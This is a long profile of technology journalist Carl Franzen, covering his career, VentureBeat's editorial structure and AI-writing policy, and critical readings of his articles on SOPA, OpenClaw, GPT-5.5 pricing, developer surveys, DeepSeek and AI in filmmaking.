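# Carl Franzen: technology journalist and executive editor of VentureBeat

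## Who is Carl Franzen, and what did he do before VentureBeat?

Carl Franzen is an American technology journalist and the executive editor of VentureBeat, a technology news site based in San Francisco. Matt Marshall, a former correspondent for The Mercury News, founded the site in 2006. VentureBeat is a trade publication, written for people who work in an industry rather than for the general public.

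Before VentureBeat, Franzen reportedly worked for The Atlantic, Talking Points Memo, The Verge, Popular Science, Xerox and Lyft, roughly in that order. Only some of the dates are firm. A hiring notice places his move from Talking Points Memo to The Verge in early 2013, and dated articles show him writing for Vice in the summer of 2017 and for Lyft in January 2023. Much of the rest depends on biographies that Franzen or his employer supplied.

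His VentureBeat biography credits him with more than 16 years in technology journalism, which puts his start at about 2010, counting back from 2026. His work at The Atlantic may date from around then, but his title, subjects and years there are unclear. His job at Talking Points Memo, a political news site, is better documented. Poynter (2013), the journalism institute, described him as a "tech reporter" there when it noted his departure on 4 February 2013.

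### "How The Web Killed SOPA and PIPA"

Franzen's best-documented work from those years is Talking Points Memo's *How The Web Killed SOPA and PIPA* (2012), which reconstructs how two copyright bills collapsed in Congress. The bills failed on Friday, 20 January 2012, and by the following Monday Boing Boing (2012), a technology and culture blog, had recommended the article and credited Franzen by name. He still features it among the work highlights on his website.

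Senator Patrick Leahy introduced the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate in May 2011. Representative Lamar Smith was the main sponsor of the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), which followed in the House that October. Both bills would have let the US Attorney General obtain court orders forcing American companies to cut ties with foreign websites. Hollywood and the recording industry wanted the Attorney General to have this power because sites such as The Pirate Bay operated overseas. In a late attempt to save PIPA, Senator Jon Kyl offered to drop a provision that would have made search engines remove links to sites accused of piracy.

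Franzen wrote mainly about how bills with bipartisan support became politically untouchable within three weeks. At the start of January, hardly anyone outside a few committees, companies and copyright circles knew about them. He covered the law itself only briefly, explaining what the court orders would do and noting that opponents called the result censorship, but saying little about why they thought so.

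Part of his answer was a small non-profit called Fight for the Future, founded in mid-2011 with a grant from the Media Democracy Fund. Its co-founder Tiffiniy Cheng told him that there had been "sustained effort" over the three months before the bills collapsed. In November 2011 the group helped bring websites and advocacy organisations into a coalition called "American Censorship", which eventually had more than 70 members, including Tumblr. The coalition's website offered a few lines of code that site owners could paste in to black out their logos, and several well-known sites did so on 16 November, the day of the first House hearing on SOPA. Cheng said that 4 million people visited the campaign's website during that hearing.

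In mid-December, a congressional committee met to amend the bill and send it forward, but a small group of opponents from both parties introduced 55 amendments. The session ran for 15 hours over two days, until Representative Jason Chaffetz persuaded Smith to adjourn and consider further hearings on the bill's effects on cybersecurity. The House never formally took up SOPA again. The holiday recess gave opponents time to organise and coincided with the Consumer Electronics Show, where Representative Darrell Issa and Senator Ron Wyden could make their case to thousands of people from the industry.

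An estimated 115,000 websites took part in the public protest that followed on Wednesday, 18 January. Wikipedia blacked out its site for 24 hours and Reddit joined the blackout, while Google and Craigslist put censor bars on their home pages but kept working. Nineteen senators and some representatives announced their opposition to the bills that day or withdrew their support.

Franzen's headline credits the Web, but his reporting is less clear-cut. All sides told him that the "bullet in the head" was a statement the day after the blackout from Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, asking for the coming vote on PIPA to be cancelled. After that, Senate staff counted only 25 or 30 votes in favour, when the bill needed 60 to get past a procedural hurdle. Staff also pointed to an interview in which Chris Dodd, the former senator who ran the film industry's trade association, seemed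 to concede. The order of events makes it plausible that the blackout influenced McConnell and Dodd. Dodd's admission that the protests had surprised his side directly supports this in his case, but Franzen did not explain McConnell's reasons.

Cheng is the only person Franzen interviewed and quoted by name. His other interviewees, congressional staff and people "close to the Web companies", are anonymous, and for Issa and Dodd he used published statements and interviews with other news organisations. The anonymity matters most where the accounts conflict. Sources on the companies' side said that PIPA's backers had told them in May that the House would deal with their objections, and that SOPA then ignored those objections. Congressional staff remembered the conversations differently. Franzen printed both versions without choosing between them, which seems right given what he had, but a reader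 cannot judge how well placed either group was.

Fight for the Future presents a similar difficulty, because much of the detail about its role, including the figure of 4 million visitors, came from its own co-founder. The tally of 70 members and the November logo protest are more reliable because they concern things that happened in public. Boing Boing called the article "a fascinating account", but that praise was not independent. Cheng had named Boing Boing as one of the sites that joined the fight in November, and the blog's writer knew her and her two colleagues personally.

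On his website, Franzen describes the piece as a "deeply reported investigation" of the online movement "and its industry backers". "Deeply reported" is fair for a story published within days, with sources in Congress and in the campaign. The article covers the industry backers less fully. It names companies that joined the protest, but does not show which of them paid for the campaign or who inside them made the decisions. Franzen was also open about his own views. In the article he counted himself among the cynics whom the protest had proved wrong, and his website now calls the legislation "overbroad".

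### The Verge, Popular Science and Vice

Franzen next worked at The Verge, a technology and culture site. Poynter reported the hire but did not give his title, and it is unclear when he left. He also wrote for the website of Popular Science, which lists him among its bylines, but his role and years there are not established.

Vice published at least twelve pieces under Franzen's name between 16 June and 21 July 2017. They included technology news, film writing and podcast interviews with the science-fiction novelists Kim Stanley Robinson and Ann Leckie. One news story, written with Jason Koebler, covered the US communications regulator's decision to let OneWeb launch internet satellites. The company planned 720 of them and promised rural areas connections as good as fibre. In another piece, Franzen used the disaster film *Geostorm* to discuss how worried people should be about geoengineering,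 the deliberate alteration of the climate.

On 15 July, Franzen reported that volunteers from a group called the Archive Team were rushing to copy the audio files of the music service SoundCloud, at high cost, after reports that the company might be running out of cash. Six days later he reported that SoundCloud had halted the project and said the service was "not going away". That same week he asked early buyers of Google Glass, the computerised spectacles that had failed with consumers, what they thought of a new version for the workplace.

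A dozen pieces in five weeks is the pace of a staff reporter or a very busy freelancer. The news site Improve the News lists Vice among the outlets where Franzen has worked, while he mentions it on his own site only as the publisher of a piece of fiction. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete, since he wrote journalism and fiction for the company. His bylines carry no job title, so they don't show whether Vice ever employed him.

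### Writing for companies

Franzen has also worked in publishing for companies outside the news industry. For example, the ride-hailing company Lyft ran an article of his on 20 January 2023. *Want a New EV?* (Franzen, 2023) describes five businesses that replace petrol or diesel engines with electric motors. Moment Motor Company in Texas had converted a 1963 GMC pickup truck, raising it from 135 to 300 horsepower. EV West in California sold kits to owners who wanted to do the conversion themselves, and Lunaz in Britain worked on Bentleys and Aston Martins. Lightning eMotors in Colorado converted buses, ambulances and delivery trucks, and the Dutch firm New Electric converted tugboats.

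Franzen explained the engineering clearly in the piece. For example, he described how Moment arranges its motors singly, in line or stacked to suit the shape of the car, and builds its battery packs from reclaimed Tesla modules. He also sensibly pointed out that converting a fleet of buses removes far more emissions than converting one driver's car.

But it is a different kind of work from the SOPA article. He interviewed no critics and gave no prices, a large omission for a reader considering converting a car. The claims about performance and output come largely from the firms themselves, such as Lightning's count of more than 300 vehicles deployed. Lyft added a notice that the article was for information only and that Lyft had no affiliation with the businesses unless stated. The notice addresses one possible conflict of interest, though Lyft still decided what its publication would run.

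His job title at Lyft, how long he worked there, and his duties and dates at Xerox are unclear. Neither job can therefore be counted as a newsroom post, and it can't be assumed that he spent all of the 16 years in his VentureBeat biography on independent reporting.

The labels on Franzen's own website do not help much in separating the two. He calls the Lyft article "reported" and describes another sample, on 3D printing in space, as a reported feature. That piece appeared on the publishing platform Medium. He uses "thought leadership", a marketing term for writing meant to establish someone as an authority, for a VentureBeat essay on AI and filmmaking and for an article about prefabricated homes for sale on Amazon, which ran in Quartz, a business news site.

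### The biographies and the awards

Published accounts of his career agree on the outline but differ in emphasis. Improve the News credits him with "over 15 years" of experience and VentureBeat with more than 16, possibly because the accounts were written at different times. Improve the News's profile mentions Popular Science, The Verge and Vice but not Lyft or Xerox, so a reader would think he had worked only in journalism. Franzen describes himself more broadly, as a "writer / editor / ai strategist" who has led digital media projects at publications and technology companies.

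The claim about awards is the least certain. According to his VentureBeat biography, Franzen launched award-winning publications, while his own site describes Franzen himself as "award-winning." Neither source names a prize or a year, and the site's "Awards & Honors" section lists no specific award. It is also unclear which publications the biography means. Franzen's site includes two projects of his own: Prompt Scene, which profiles AI artists and their tools, and The One Big Story, which gives the day's main story in under a minute. He doesn't mention an award for either.

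The late 2014 rebuild of Popular Science's website could be another candidate, but Dave Mosher, who signed the magazine's announcement of it, thanked the parent company's web developers and did not mention Franzen. Franzen may well have launched something else that won a prize at one of the magazines or companies. Until he or VentureBeat names it, the award-winning launches remain an unconfirmed claim from his biography.

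## What is his job at VentureBeat?

As executive editor, Franzen helps choose VentureBeat's news and writes a large share of it. He probably joined in 2023, but that year is an estimate. Lyft published his article on electric conversions in January 2023, and by the second half of 2025 he was at VentureBeat with his present title. No hiring notice gives a more exact date. Talking Biz News, which covers business journalists' job changes, has run VentureBeat staff notices since April 2023 and reported the hiring of three of his colleagues, but not his own. That is weak evidence either way, because such sites report only some appointments. It is also unclear whether he joined as executive editor or got the title later.

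### Daily work

Franzen described the job to Waters in *PAN Press Pass*, a series of interviews with journalists by the public relations agency PAN Communications. The interview is undated, but it probably took place between June and November 2025, because he spoke of VentureBeat's June conference as past and did not mention Karyne Levy, who became managing editor that November.

At that point he was writing more than he was editing. He counted a core staff of three: himself; Michael Nuñez, then the editorial director; and Emilia David, the senior AI reporter, who had come from The Verge. Freelancers added a couple of pieces a week. Franzen said the team was writing at least one or two pieces a day, and much of his own work was breaking news, product announcements and new features. He also went through story ideas from public relations people and the communications staff of companies VentureBeat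 covers. He checked social media for announcements that nobody had sent the site in advance under embargo, an agreement to hold a story until a set time.

He could usually handle embargoed news from a very large company the night before publication. If the company wanted to give an interview, he needed at least two days. Smaller vendors had to approach him at least a week ahead, but a month was too early because things would change. These rules are practical for a newsroom of three, though they make it easiest for the biggest companies to get quick coverage.

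Franzen attributed the small staff to the economics of digital media. In the early 2010s, he said, investors' money was plentiful, and companies hired and expanded. Since then, publishers had kept their overheads as low as possible, and well-known journalists had left for Substack or started their own ventures. But he told Waters that all three of them liked to write, so it was "not a bad situation at all". He was talking to people who wanted coverage, and he explained in detail how to get it but said little about how he assigns or edits other people's stories.

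### The other editors

VentureBeat's founder, Matt Marshall, is both chief executive and editor in chief, according to his author page, VentureBeat's *Matt Marshall*. Michael Nuñez arrived in spring 2023, as Roush (2023) reported on 1 April in *VentureBeat hires Nuñez as editorial director*. He had been a senior marketing manager at the venture capital firm Playground Global and, before that, an editor at Forbes, Mashable and Gizmodo. His author page, VentureBeat's *Michael Nuñez*, describes him as leading the coverage of artificial intelligence and enterprise data.

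Levy came from TechCrunch, where she had been deputy managing editor. Roush (2025), in *VentureBeat hires TechCrunch’s Levy as ME*, reported her appointment on 5 November 2025. The best evidence of how Marshall divides the work is his announcement on VentureBeat. He wrote that a managing editor used to be the last person to check the copy, but he wanted someone to build workflows and connect the newsroom with the survey team, events and marketing. He said he had been looking for an organiser who enjoys running a complicated machine, rather than a writer who enjoys getting a byline. Levy would work alongside Franzen, "our executive editor, who continues to drive news decision-making".

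So Franzen decides on news and Levy runs the operation. "Continues" also implies that he had this responsibility before she came. But the remark is one clause in a note welcoming Levy, and Marshall did not explain whom Franzen manages or who decides when editors disagree. MediaPost's *Karyne Levy Named Managing Editor Of 'VentureBeat'* confirms the appointment but otherwise relies on Marshall's words.

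Franzen's role was harder to distinguish from Nuñez's. Nuñez led AI coverage and Franzen drove news decisions, but most of VentureBeat's news was about AI. In *Recipe Card*, a joint profile of the two men dated 30 August, Gage (2026) called them "two sides of the same coin" and noted that they covered the same topics. The split may have depended on who was free. "We all pinch hit and jump in wherever is needed," Franzen told Waters.

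Five days after that profile, on 4 September, *VentureBeat editorial director departs* (Roush, 2026) reported that Nuñez had left, without giving a reason or naming a successor. Talking Biz News later publicised VentureBeat's search for an enterprise AI reporter but did not report a new title for Franzen. VentureBeat's author pages are not a reliable guide to recent changes, since Nuñez's still called him editorial director after he had left. Franzen may well have taken on some of Nuñez's work in so small a newsroom, but there is no sign that he has taken over the post, and his last confirmed title is still executive editor.

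### A narrower publication

VentureBeat used to cover technology much more widely. In 2008 Marshall invited the journalist Dean Takahashi to build GamesBeat, a channel about the games business. In April 2025 the company made GamesBeat a separate business, with Takahashi as editorial director. Marshall wrote in *VentureBeat spins out GamesBeat, accelerates enterprise AI mission* that VentureBeat would now concentrate on AI, data and security for companies. In the press release, VentureBeat described itself as "fully dedicated to serving enterprise technical decision-makers", the people who choose and deploy technology for a business.

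The separation completed a change that had begun years earlier. Marshall dates VentureBeat's commitment to enterprise AI to 2016. *Returning to VentureBeat as a Contributing Writer* (Yeung, 2024) describes the same shift from a freelancer's perspective. Ken Yeung had a broad mandate when he first worked there in 2015, but when he came back in April 2024, for what turned out to be three months, he was to write only about AI. He observed that the site had been narrowing its coverage to data and AI in companies "for the past few years". If Franzen did join in 2023, VentureBeat was already specialising by then.

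The press release is less reliable as a description of the business. VentureBeat claimed to have reached more than 31 million readers "to date", but that running total shows little about how many people read the site now. The company also claimed to have grown "without relying on outside capital", but venture capital firms invested in it in 2014 and 2015, so the claim can be true only of later years.

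VentureBeat earns money from advertising and events, and the press release mentions more than 20 events a year. In a spring 2023 Digiday interview excerpted by Talking Biz News, Gina Joseph, then VentureBeat's chief strategy officer, said event sponsorship had roughly doubled in a year. Marshall said the new focus would give readers sharper insights and "deliver unparalleled results for our advertisers". Some of those advertisers presumably sell the kinds of product that Franzen covers. This makes his independence in choosing news more important, though it is normal in the trade press and is not evidence that advertisers influence his choices.

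### Marshall's survey plan

Marshall also wants VentureBeat to produce information that readers can't get elsewhere. When he announced Levy's hiring, he argued that experts and companies can now publish directly, so being a "secondary source" is no longer enough. He planned to make VentureBeat a primary source by surveying its readers about which vector stores they use (databases that let AI systems search by meaning), which data governance problems are most pressing, and how they budget for generative AI.

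The company has since hired staff and published stories as part of the plan. It hired Rob Strechay from theCUBE Research as its first lead analyst. AInauten News' *VentureBeat names Rob Strechay as its first Lead Analyst* (2026) dates the appointment to 19 August. VentureBeat's September survey asked about orchestration, the coordination of AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps). VentureBeat reported that twice as many companies used OpenAI's orchestration platform as used Anthropic's.

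The same story included contrary data from Ramp, a corporate card company, which had reported that more businesses now pay for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Both findings can be true, because a company may pay one supplier for a model and use another's platform to run its agents. Both samples are also limited. Ramp's data covers only its own customers, and VentureBeat surveyed its own community, whose members follow AI closely and may be ahead of companies in general.

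It is unclear how much of this work Franzen does. The stories on the September survey and Strechay's appointment appear on Marshall's author page. Franzen described writing product announcements, which are closer to the secondary reporting that Marshall considers insufficient by itself. But VentureBeat could hardly drop these announcements, because a technology chief choosing between two products needs to know what they do as well as how many other companies have bought them.

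### Writing with AI tools

VentureBeat's known policy on AI-assisted writing dates from spring 2023. Nuñez wrote it and defended it publicly. At a San Francisco Press Club event, he said the site was using Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology, to help write and edit articles. He compared the chatbot to "having another person on the team". Reporters could use "sentences and fragments" from it without telling readers, provided the text was truthful and somebody had verified it independently. He said he could probably turn press releases into articles automatically but wasn't trying to. Rachel Metz of Bloomberg, who moderated the panel, reported his remarks, and Talking Biz News published an extract.

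His most quoted remark was about disclosure: "I don't think our readers care, to be totally honest." Futurism, a technology news site, replied that telling people where information comes from is good practice, particularly as chatbots often give no sources or invent them. It added that CNET, Bankrate and Men's Journal had made similar promises about fact-checking but still published bad AI-assisted work. Engadget's *VentureBeat is the latest publication to use AI in its articles* reported that more than half of CNET's AI-written financial explainers had needed corrections, and that some had effectively plagiarised their sources.

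CNET is an imperfect comparison because it had AI write entire articles, which VentureBeat did not intend to do. But plagiarism is also a problem when AI writes only fragments, because a reporter can verify that a sentence is true without discovering that the chatbot copied it.

Nuñez answered the criticism in a memo to staff, which Roush (2023) printed in full on 2 May in *How VentureBeat plans to use AI in its content*. He called the Bloomberg story "sensationalized" and described AI as a creative partner. Reporters could use it to get past writer's block, explore new angles and brainstorm headlines and opening lines, but they were not to paste in a chatbot's output blindly or let it write an entire story. Human copy editors would review, edit and fact-check every article, AI-assisted or not. He hoped AI would be used at every stage from pitch to publication by the end of the year.

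He defended the plan by arguing that AI could free reporters to do more interviews and deeper analysis. He conceded that it was biased and inconsistent, "but so are humans", and said it might help to offset their fatigue and groupthink. He added that doctors were already using it and that the Associated Press had been generating stories with it for nearly a decade.

Nuñez's argument about time is the most persuasive, but it depends on how a newsroom uses the hours it saves. He also promised "more, better stories at scale", and an hour used for an extra interview can't also go to an extra article. His point about human bias is weaker, because readers can hold a named reporter responsible for a biased sentence but can't judge a chatbot's part in a story if they don't know it had one. Nuñez did not address disclosure in the memo, so his earlier position that small verified passages need no label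 apparently stood.

He had also predicted that people would discuss the issue for six months and that it would not matter in two years. Nearly two and a half years later, on 23 September 2025, he was a guest on Big Valley Marketing's podcast *Pressing Matters* to discuss whether AI could improve journalism. In another episode, David talked about using AI to help her judge which stories suit VentureBeat's readers. This differs from the uses in Nuñez's memo because it affects which stories get written, but it fits his hope of bringing AI in from the pitch onwards.

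VentureBeat does not appear to have published a revised policy, and it is unclear whether the 2023 rules remained in force after Nuñez left. The site does label AI-generated pictures. Marshall's GamesBeat announcement credits an image to Google's Gemini, and Franzen's *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (2026) credits its illustration to OpenAI's image generator.

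Franzen has made no known public comment on the writing policy, and he may not have worked at VentureBeat when Nuñez wrote it. He is clearly interested in making things with AI, since his website has a section for AI videos. But the site has no statement about using chatbots to write news, and Nuñez's views on that subject may differ from Franzen's.

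## How does he cover AI for technical readers in companies?

When VentureBeat advertised for an enterprise AI reporter in October 2026, it described its readers as directors and vice presidents of technical functions who build and deploy AI inside large companies and who "come to us to decide something" (Roush, 2026). These readers are about to spend a lot of money, while vendors make claims about performance and cost faster than buyers can test them.

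The new reporter's job is therefore to find out what a newly released product costs, what it breaks, who is quietly not adopting it and what a buyer should change as a result. VentureBeat wants someone who will test vendors' claims and tell readers which parts are true. Applicants have to send three articles that they originated. Reporters can spend three weeks on a story if the sourcing requires it.

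This describes a future colleague who will report to Marshall, so it is the publication's standard, not Franzen's account of his own method. He told Waters that much of his work was breaking news and product announcements, which makes the standard a demanding one to apply to him. But he writes for the same readers, and they need the same answers whoever writes the article.

### OpenClaw 2.0

Franzen's article of 31 August 2026 on OpenClaw 2.0 shows how he turns an announcement into advice. OpenClaw is open-source software that lets a language model work as an agent on a user's computer and take instructions through apps such as WhatsApp. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, and it spread quickly. VentureBeat's *NanoClaw solves one of OpenClaw's biggest security issues* (2026) reported that OpenClaw's "permissionless" design had alarmed developers and security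 teams. NanoClaw, a lighter and more secure alternative, appeared on 31 January 2026.

Franzen opened with Google search data showing that interest in OpenClaw had fallen sharply since March. He then reported a rebuilt browser interface, cloud sessions that colleagues can share, and a larger set of security controls. Within a few paragraphs he turned to what this meant for companies. He thought the changes brought OpenClaw, which had mostly been a tool that one developer ran alone, closer to something an organisation could deploy for its employees. He also considered whether the new version had dealt with the worries that led to NanoClaw, and answered "increasingly yes at the capability level — but not necessarily by default".

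That qualification matters more to a buyer than the list of features. Sandboxing confines an agent to a sealed-off part of a computer, so a mistake or an attack does less damage. Role-based permissions limit what each employee can do, and auditing records who did what. Software can offer all three, but some may be switched off or loosely configured when a company installs it, so a technology chief who saw only the feature list might count on protection that nobody had set up.

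Franzen explained the permissions in practical terms. An employee with limited access can ask for administrator rights, but another administrator has to approve the request. The owner of a shared session decides whether a colleague may read it, suggest changes, work on a draft or take part directly. The system can also record who started a conversation and who submitted each prompt, which an auditor would need if something went wrong. Franzen admitted that the administrative features were "not especially flashy", but rightly judged that they might be among the most important in the release for a company with dozens or hundreds of users.

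His evidence for the new features came mainly from the project's own announcement and release notes, and from Steinberger's posts on X. Steinberger wrote that shared sessions had been "a game changer" for his team and that coding tools on a single machine now felt like relics. Franzen attributed the remarks to him, then discussed what such a change would mean for companies without considering whether a team that hadn't built the software would have the same experience. He did label the picture of the new interface as a promotional screenshot.

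The timing partly explains this, because Steinberger posted early on 31 August and Franzen published at 8:26 that evening, Pacific time. Someone judging security within a day of a release can hardly have more to go on than documentation and perhaps a short trial. A company would still have to run its own tests before giving an agent access to its files.

### Model prices and benchmarks

New models give buyers more numbers to compare. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, and Franzen (2026) covered it the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is here, and it's no potato*. The title refers to the model's reported codename, "Spud". He drew on a press call with OpenAI executives and material the company had shared in advance.

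His headline was that GPT-5.5 narrowly beat Claude Mythos Preview, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which measures how well a model completes tasks in a computer's command line. The scores were 82.7% and 82.0%, which Franzen called "essentially a statistical tie" in his second paragraph. He explained that Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected partners and government agencies, so most of his readers couldn't buy it. Further down, he included the more useful comparison for them, the 69.4% scored by Claude Opus 4.7, which they could buy.

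He printed a long table of results whose figures match those in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. To his credit, he included the results of SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, which readers choosing a model to write code needed to see. GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on it, behind Opus 4.7 at 64.3% and Mythos at 77.8%. *GPT-5.5 Capabilities and Reactions* cites a complaint from the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI had rather buried this result in favour of one of its own internal tests. It also reports that Cline, which makes an AI coding agent, confirmed OpenAI's Terminal-Bench score.

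Franzen's overall tally is harder to follow. He wrote that among models open to the public, GPT-5.5 led on 14 benchmarks, Opus 4.7 on four and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on two, but soon afterwards put Gemini's count at three. His table has 19 rows, and seven of them have no score for either Opus or Gemini. GPT-5.5 leads in ten of the other 12. He may have counted from a longer list, but readers could not check the total against his table.

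Prices matter at least as much to a company that will run a model thousands of times a day. Developers pay by the token, a short piece of text, with separate rates for the text they send and the text the model generates. Franzen reported that GPT-5.5 would cost twice as much as GPT-5.4. He also wrote, mistakenly, that OpenAI had doubled the price again for GPT-5.5 Pro, a version for the most demanding work. His own price table shows Pro costing six times as much as the standard model.

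In a later article, Franzen reported that the Chinese developer Z.ai had kept the price of its new model, GLM-5.3, the same as its predecessor's. A buyer can use the figures in both articles to work out the cost of a job. For example, if an agent using GPT-5.5 reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 while reviewing part of a company's code, the reading costs $1.00 at $5 per million tokens and the writing costs $0.60 at $30 per million, for a total of $1.60.

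| Model | Per million tokens in | Per million tokens out | Sample job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $0.37 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15.00 | $0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $30.00 | $1.60 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | $30.00 | $180.00 | $9.60 |

A thousand such jobs would cost about $370 with GLM-5.3, $1,600 with GPT-5.5 and $9,600 with Pro. The cheapest model may still be poor value if staff have to find and fix its mistakes.

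Franzen reported that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 needs fewer tokens for the same task, which would offset part of the price increase, but he gave no figure for the saving. In the sample job, reading the code costs $1.00 with GPT-5.5, more than the entire job costs with GPT-5.4. Shorter answers alone could not make up the difference, so GPT-5.5 would also have to read less. A worked example like this would have helped his readers decide whether to switch.

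Before giving GPT-5.5's prices, he told developers that they could not yet build the model into their own software. He also pointed out that the cheap "mini" and "nano" versions of GPT-5.4 had no GPT-5.5 equivalent, and that a faster mode in OpenAI's coding tool produced tokens 1.5 times as quickly for 2.5 times the price.

He was less demanding about quality. He quoted four admirers of the model, including an anonymous Nvidia engineer who compared losing access to losing a limb, but no disappointed users. A later assessment, *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles, and overall intelligence*, agreed that the results were strong but warned that the model had difficulty distinguishing questions it could answer from those it couldn't. VentureBeat's advertisement refers to this kind of problem as "what it breaks". Franzen could not easily have established it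 on launch day, but he could have warned readers that such problems often take longer to appear than benchmark scores.

### The BairesDev survey

Vendor surveys need similar care. *Only 9% of developers think AI code can be used without human oversight* (Franzen, 2025) covered research by BairesDev, which supplies companies with software developers, mainly from Latin America. Franzen published the article on 11 November, the day before the company's press release, so VentureBeat evidently had early access.

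BairesDev, which ran the survey, sells skilled workers' time, so it benefits if companies still need such people to check what AI writes. The result may still be right, but the wording of the question is worth examining.

For its *Dev Barometer Q4 2025* (2025), BairesDev asked 501 developers how reliable they found AI-generated code in their work. The 9% had chosen "very reliable", which the survey defined as "I rarely find errors and often use it as-is". Another 56% found the code somewhat reliable and usually edited it, 23% found it somewhat unreliable, 5% found it very unreliable, and 7% were unsure. The question did not cover whether AI code can be used without human oversight. The headline therefore overstates the result, because a developer could often use code unchanged and still want a colleague to review it.

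Franzen's article is close to the company's own interpretation, though. In BairesDev's press release, *65% of Developers Expect Their Roles To Be Redefined by AI* (2025), only 9% trust AI code enough "to implement as is". The release also attributes the 65% in its title to "senior developers", as does a summary of Franzen's article. In the full results, the 65% refers to developers in general, and 43% of the respondents ranked below senior level, including 17% who were juniors.

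Better evidence supports the same conclusion. Techzine's *Developers frustrated with AI-generated code* describes a 2025 survey of more than 49,000 people by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Only 3.1% trusted AI's results without reservation. The questions differ, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but Franzen's broader message that most developers want to check the code was correct in late 2025.

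### Safety

Safety comes up in all these articles as a practical matter for companies. In the BairesDev story it means having people review code, and in the OpenClaw story it means controlling what an agent and its users can do. In the GPT-5.5 story, Franzen explained that OpenAI rated the model a "High" risk for biological and cybersecurity capabilities and had put stricter filters on security-related requests. Verified defenders, such as those who protect power grids, could apply for a version that refuses less often. A security chief could act on that information. But Franzen also presented OpenAI's stated aim in his own voice, writing that the company was working with governments to ensure that the tools would strengthen digital defences. He offered no evidence about how well the filters worked.

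His GLM-5.3 article begins with the model's cybersecurity abilities. The model had reportedly found a previously unknown vulnerability in Cursor, an AI code editor. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai was concerned enough about the model's skill at exploiting such flaws that it did safety testing before releasing the weights, the trained parameters that let others run the model themselves.

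No article by Franzen about wider AI risk, such as people losing control of advanced systems, has come to light.

### DeepSeek and ChatGPT

Franzen sometimes argues a case in the first person. In late January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a low-cost model that worked through problems step by step before answering. Its app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US download chart, and investors sold shares in chip makers such as Nvidia. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" (Fortune, 2025).

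Franzen replied on 27 January with VentureBeat's *Calm down* (2025), which another site reposted as *DeepSeek R1 is great, but ChatGPT still has the AI advantage* (2025). He conceded that R1 was good. It scored 97.3% on a set of mathematics problems, against 96.4% for OpenAI's comparable model, o1, and was slightly ahead on a coding test. He put DeepSeek's price at $0.14 per million tokens and OpenAI's at $7.50.

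But he thought ChatGPT was still the better product. R1 could extract text from an uploaded picture but could not interpret the picture, and it had no image generation or voice mode. Franzen had used ChatGPT's vision feature to help him repair his bike and maintain his air conditioner. He also argued that DeepSeek owed much to American research and had probably trained on material generated by an OpenAI model. He therefore thought the panic among investors was premature, and he added that OpenAI had never paid him.

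The argument works better for someone choosing an app than for VentureBeat's usual reader. A company that wants a model to process contracts or write code may not care about voice or pictures, and could easily choose a model because its price is one-fiftieth as high. Franzen called R1 open source but didn't discuss what a company might gain by running it on its own computers. He also gave a single price for each company, whereas he later listed input and output prices separately for GPT-5.5.

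He was right to be cautious about writing off OpenAI. By March 2025 the company had 400 million users, according to SpaceDaily. Its chief product officer, Kevin Weil, claimed a lead of three to six months over competitors but conceded that OpenAI would probably not have a 12-month lead again. Franzen had allowed for the gap to narrow, since he expected DeepSeek to add vision and voice.

Franzen was commenting on one week's panic, but the most accessible quotation makes his comment look like a lasting verdict. Improve the News quotes him as saying "it's not time to dismiss ChatGPT" and dates this 1 March 2025. The original sentence was more than a month older and ended "or U.S. AI investments just yet", with "just yet" limiting his judgement to that moment.

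### AI in film and art

Franzen's enthusiasm is clearest when he writes about art. He lists his VentureBeat article *AI is the sixth great revolution in filmmaking* first among the work highlights on his website. He wrote it in June 2024, the week the start-up Luma AI released Dream Machine, a free tool that turns text or a still image into a short video.

He counted silent film, sound, colour, home video, and the internet with mobile devices as the first five revolutions. Silent film let audiences watch the same performance again in another place, while sound and colour made films more realistic. Camcorders let ordinary families make their own films, and smartphones and the web let them show those films to the world. He argued that all five helped people record or animate something and share it, whereas AI let a person turn an imagined scene directly into moving pictures, without actors,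 a crew or drawing skills. He therefore thought AI might be the most important change since the invention of film.

He acknowledged the technology's limits at the time. Dream Machine made five-second clips, and its rival Runway made 18-second ones. Characters and settings changed from one clip to the next, and most tools produced no sound. He did not expect a single prompt to yield a full Hollywood film in the foreseeable future. But people were already working around these problems to make long films, and he predicted that AI would soon take over some productions entirely. A year later, Rottenberg (2025) wrote in *If Anyone Can Make A Movie Now, What Does Hollywood Still Stand For?* that AI could bring a creative rebirth or speed up Hollywood's slide into irrelevance.

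The most serious objection is that developers trained the models on vast amounts of copyrighted material without asking or paying the owners, which Franzen accepted was very probably true. He had mixed feelings, as a writer whose own work had "undoubtedly" been included. But he called himself "a proponent of AI in general and in the arts specifically" and did not think the practice should be banned or even penalized. He argued that directors borrow from paintings without paying the painters, and that Google had long copied much of the web for its own products.

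Critics reply that no human can absorb as much as a model does. Franzen dismissed this as "poppycock", arguing that the difference is only one of degree. If a superhero could read and watch everything ever made, he asked, would anyone forbid the superhero to take inspiration from it?

The example is vivid, but differences of degree can matter a great deal. One director who borrows from a painter hardly affects the painter's income. A service that learns from millions of works and sells cheap substitutes to everyone could affect the income of a whole profession, and a superhero who did the same would face similar complaints. Franzen said that AI need not replace human creators, but he did not examine what would happen to their jobs. IMD, a business school, lists both intellectual property and the effect on workers among the concerns the film industry has to address.

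He also doubted that developers could measure how much each piece of training data had influenced a model, which would make compensation hard to divide. A licence avoids this problem because the developer pays for access to a collection. Runway later agreed with the film studio Lionsgate to train a model on the studio's content, according to IMD. Such deals show that developers can get permission, though they are easier for a studio with a large catalogue than for an individual artist.

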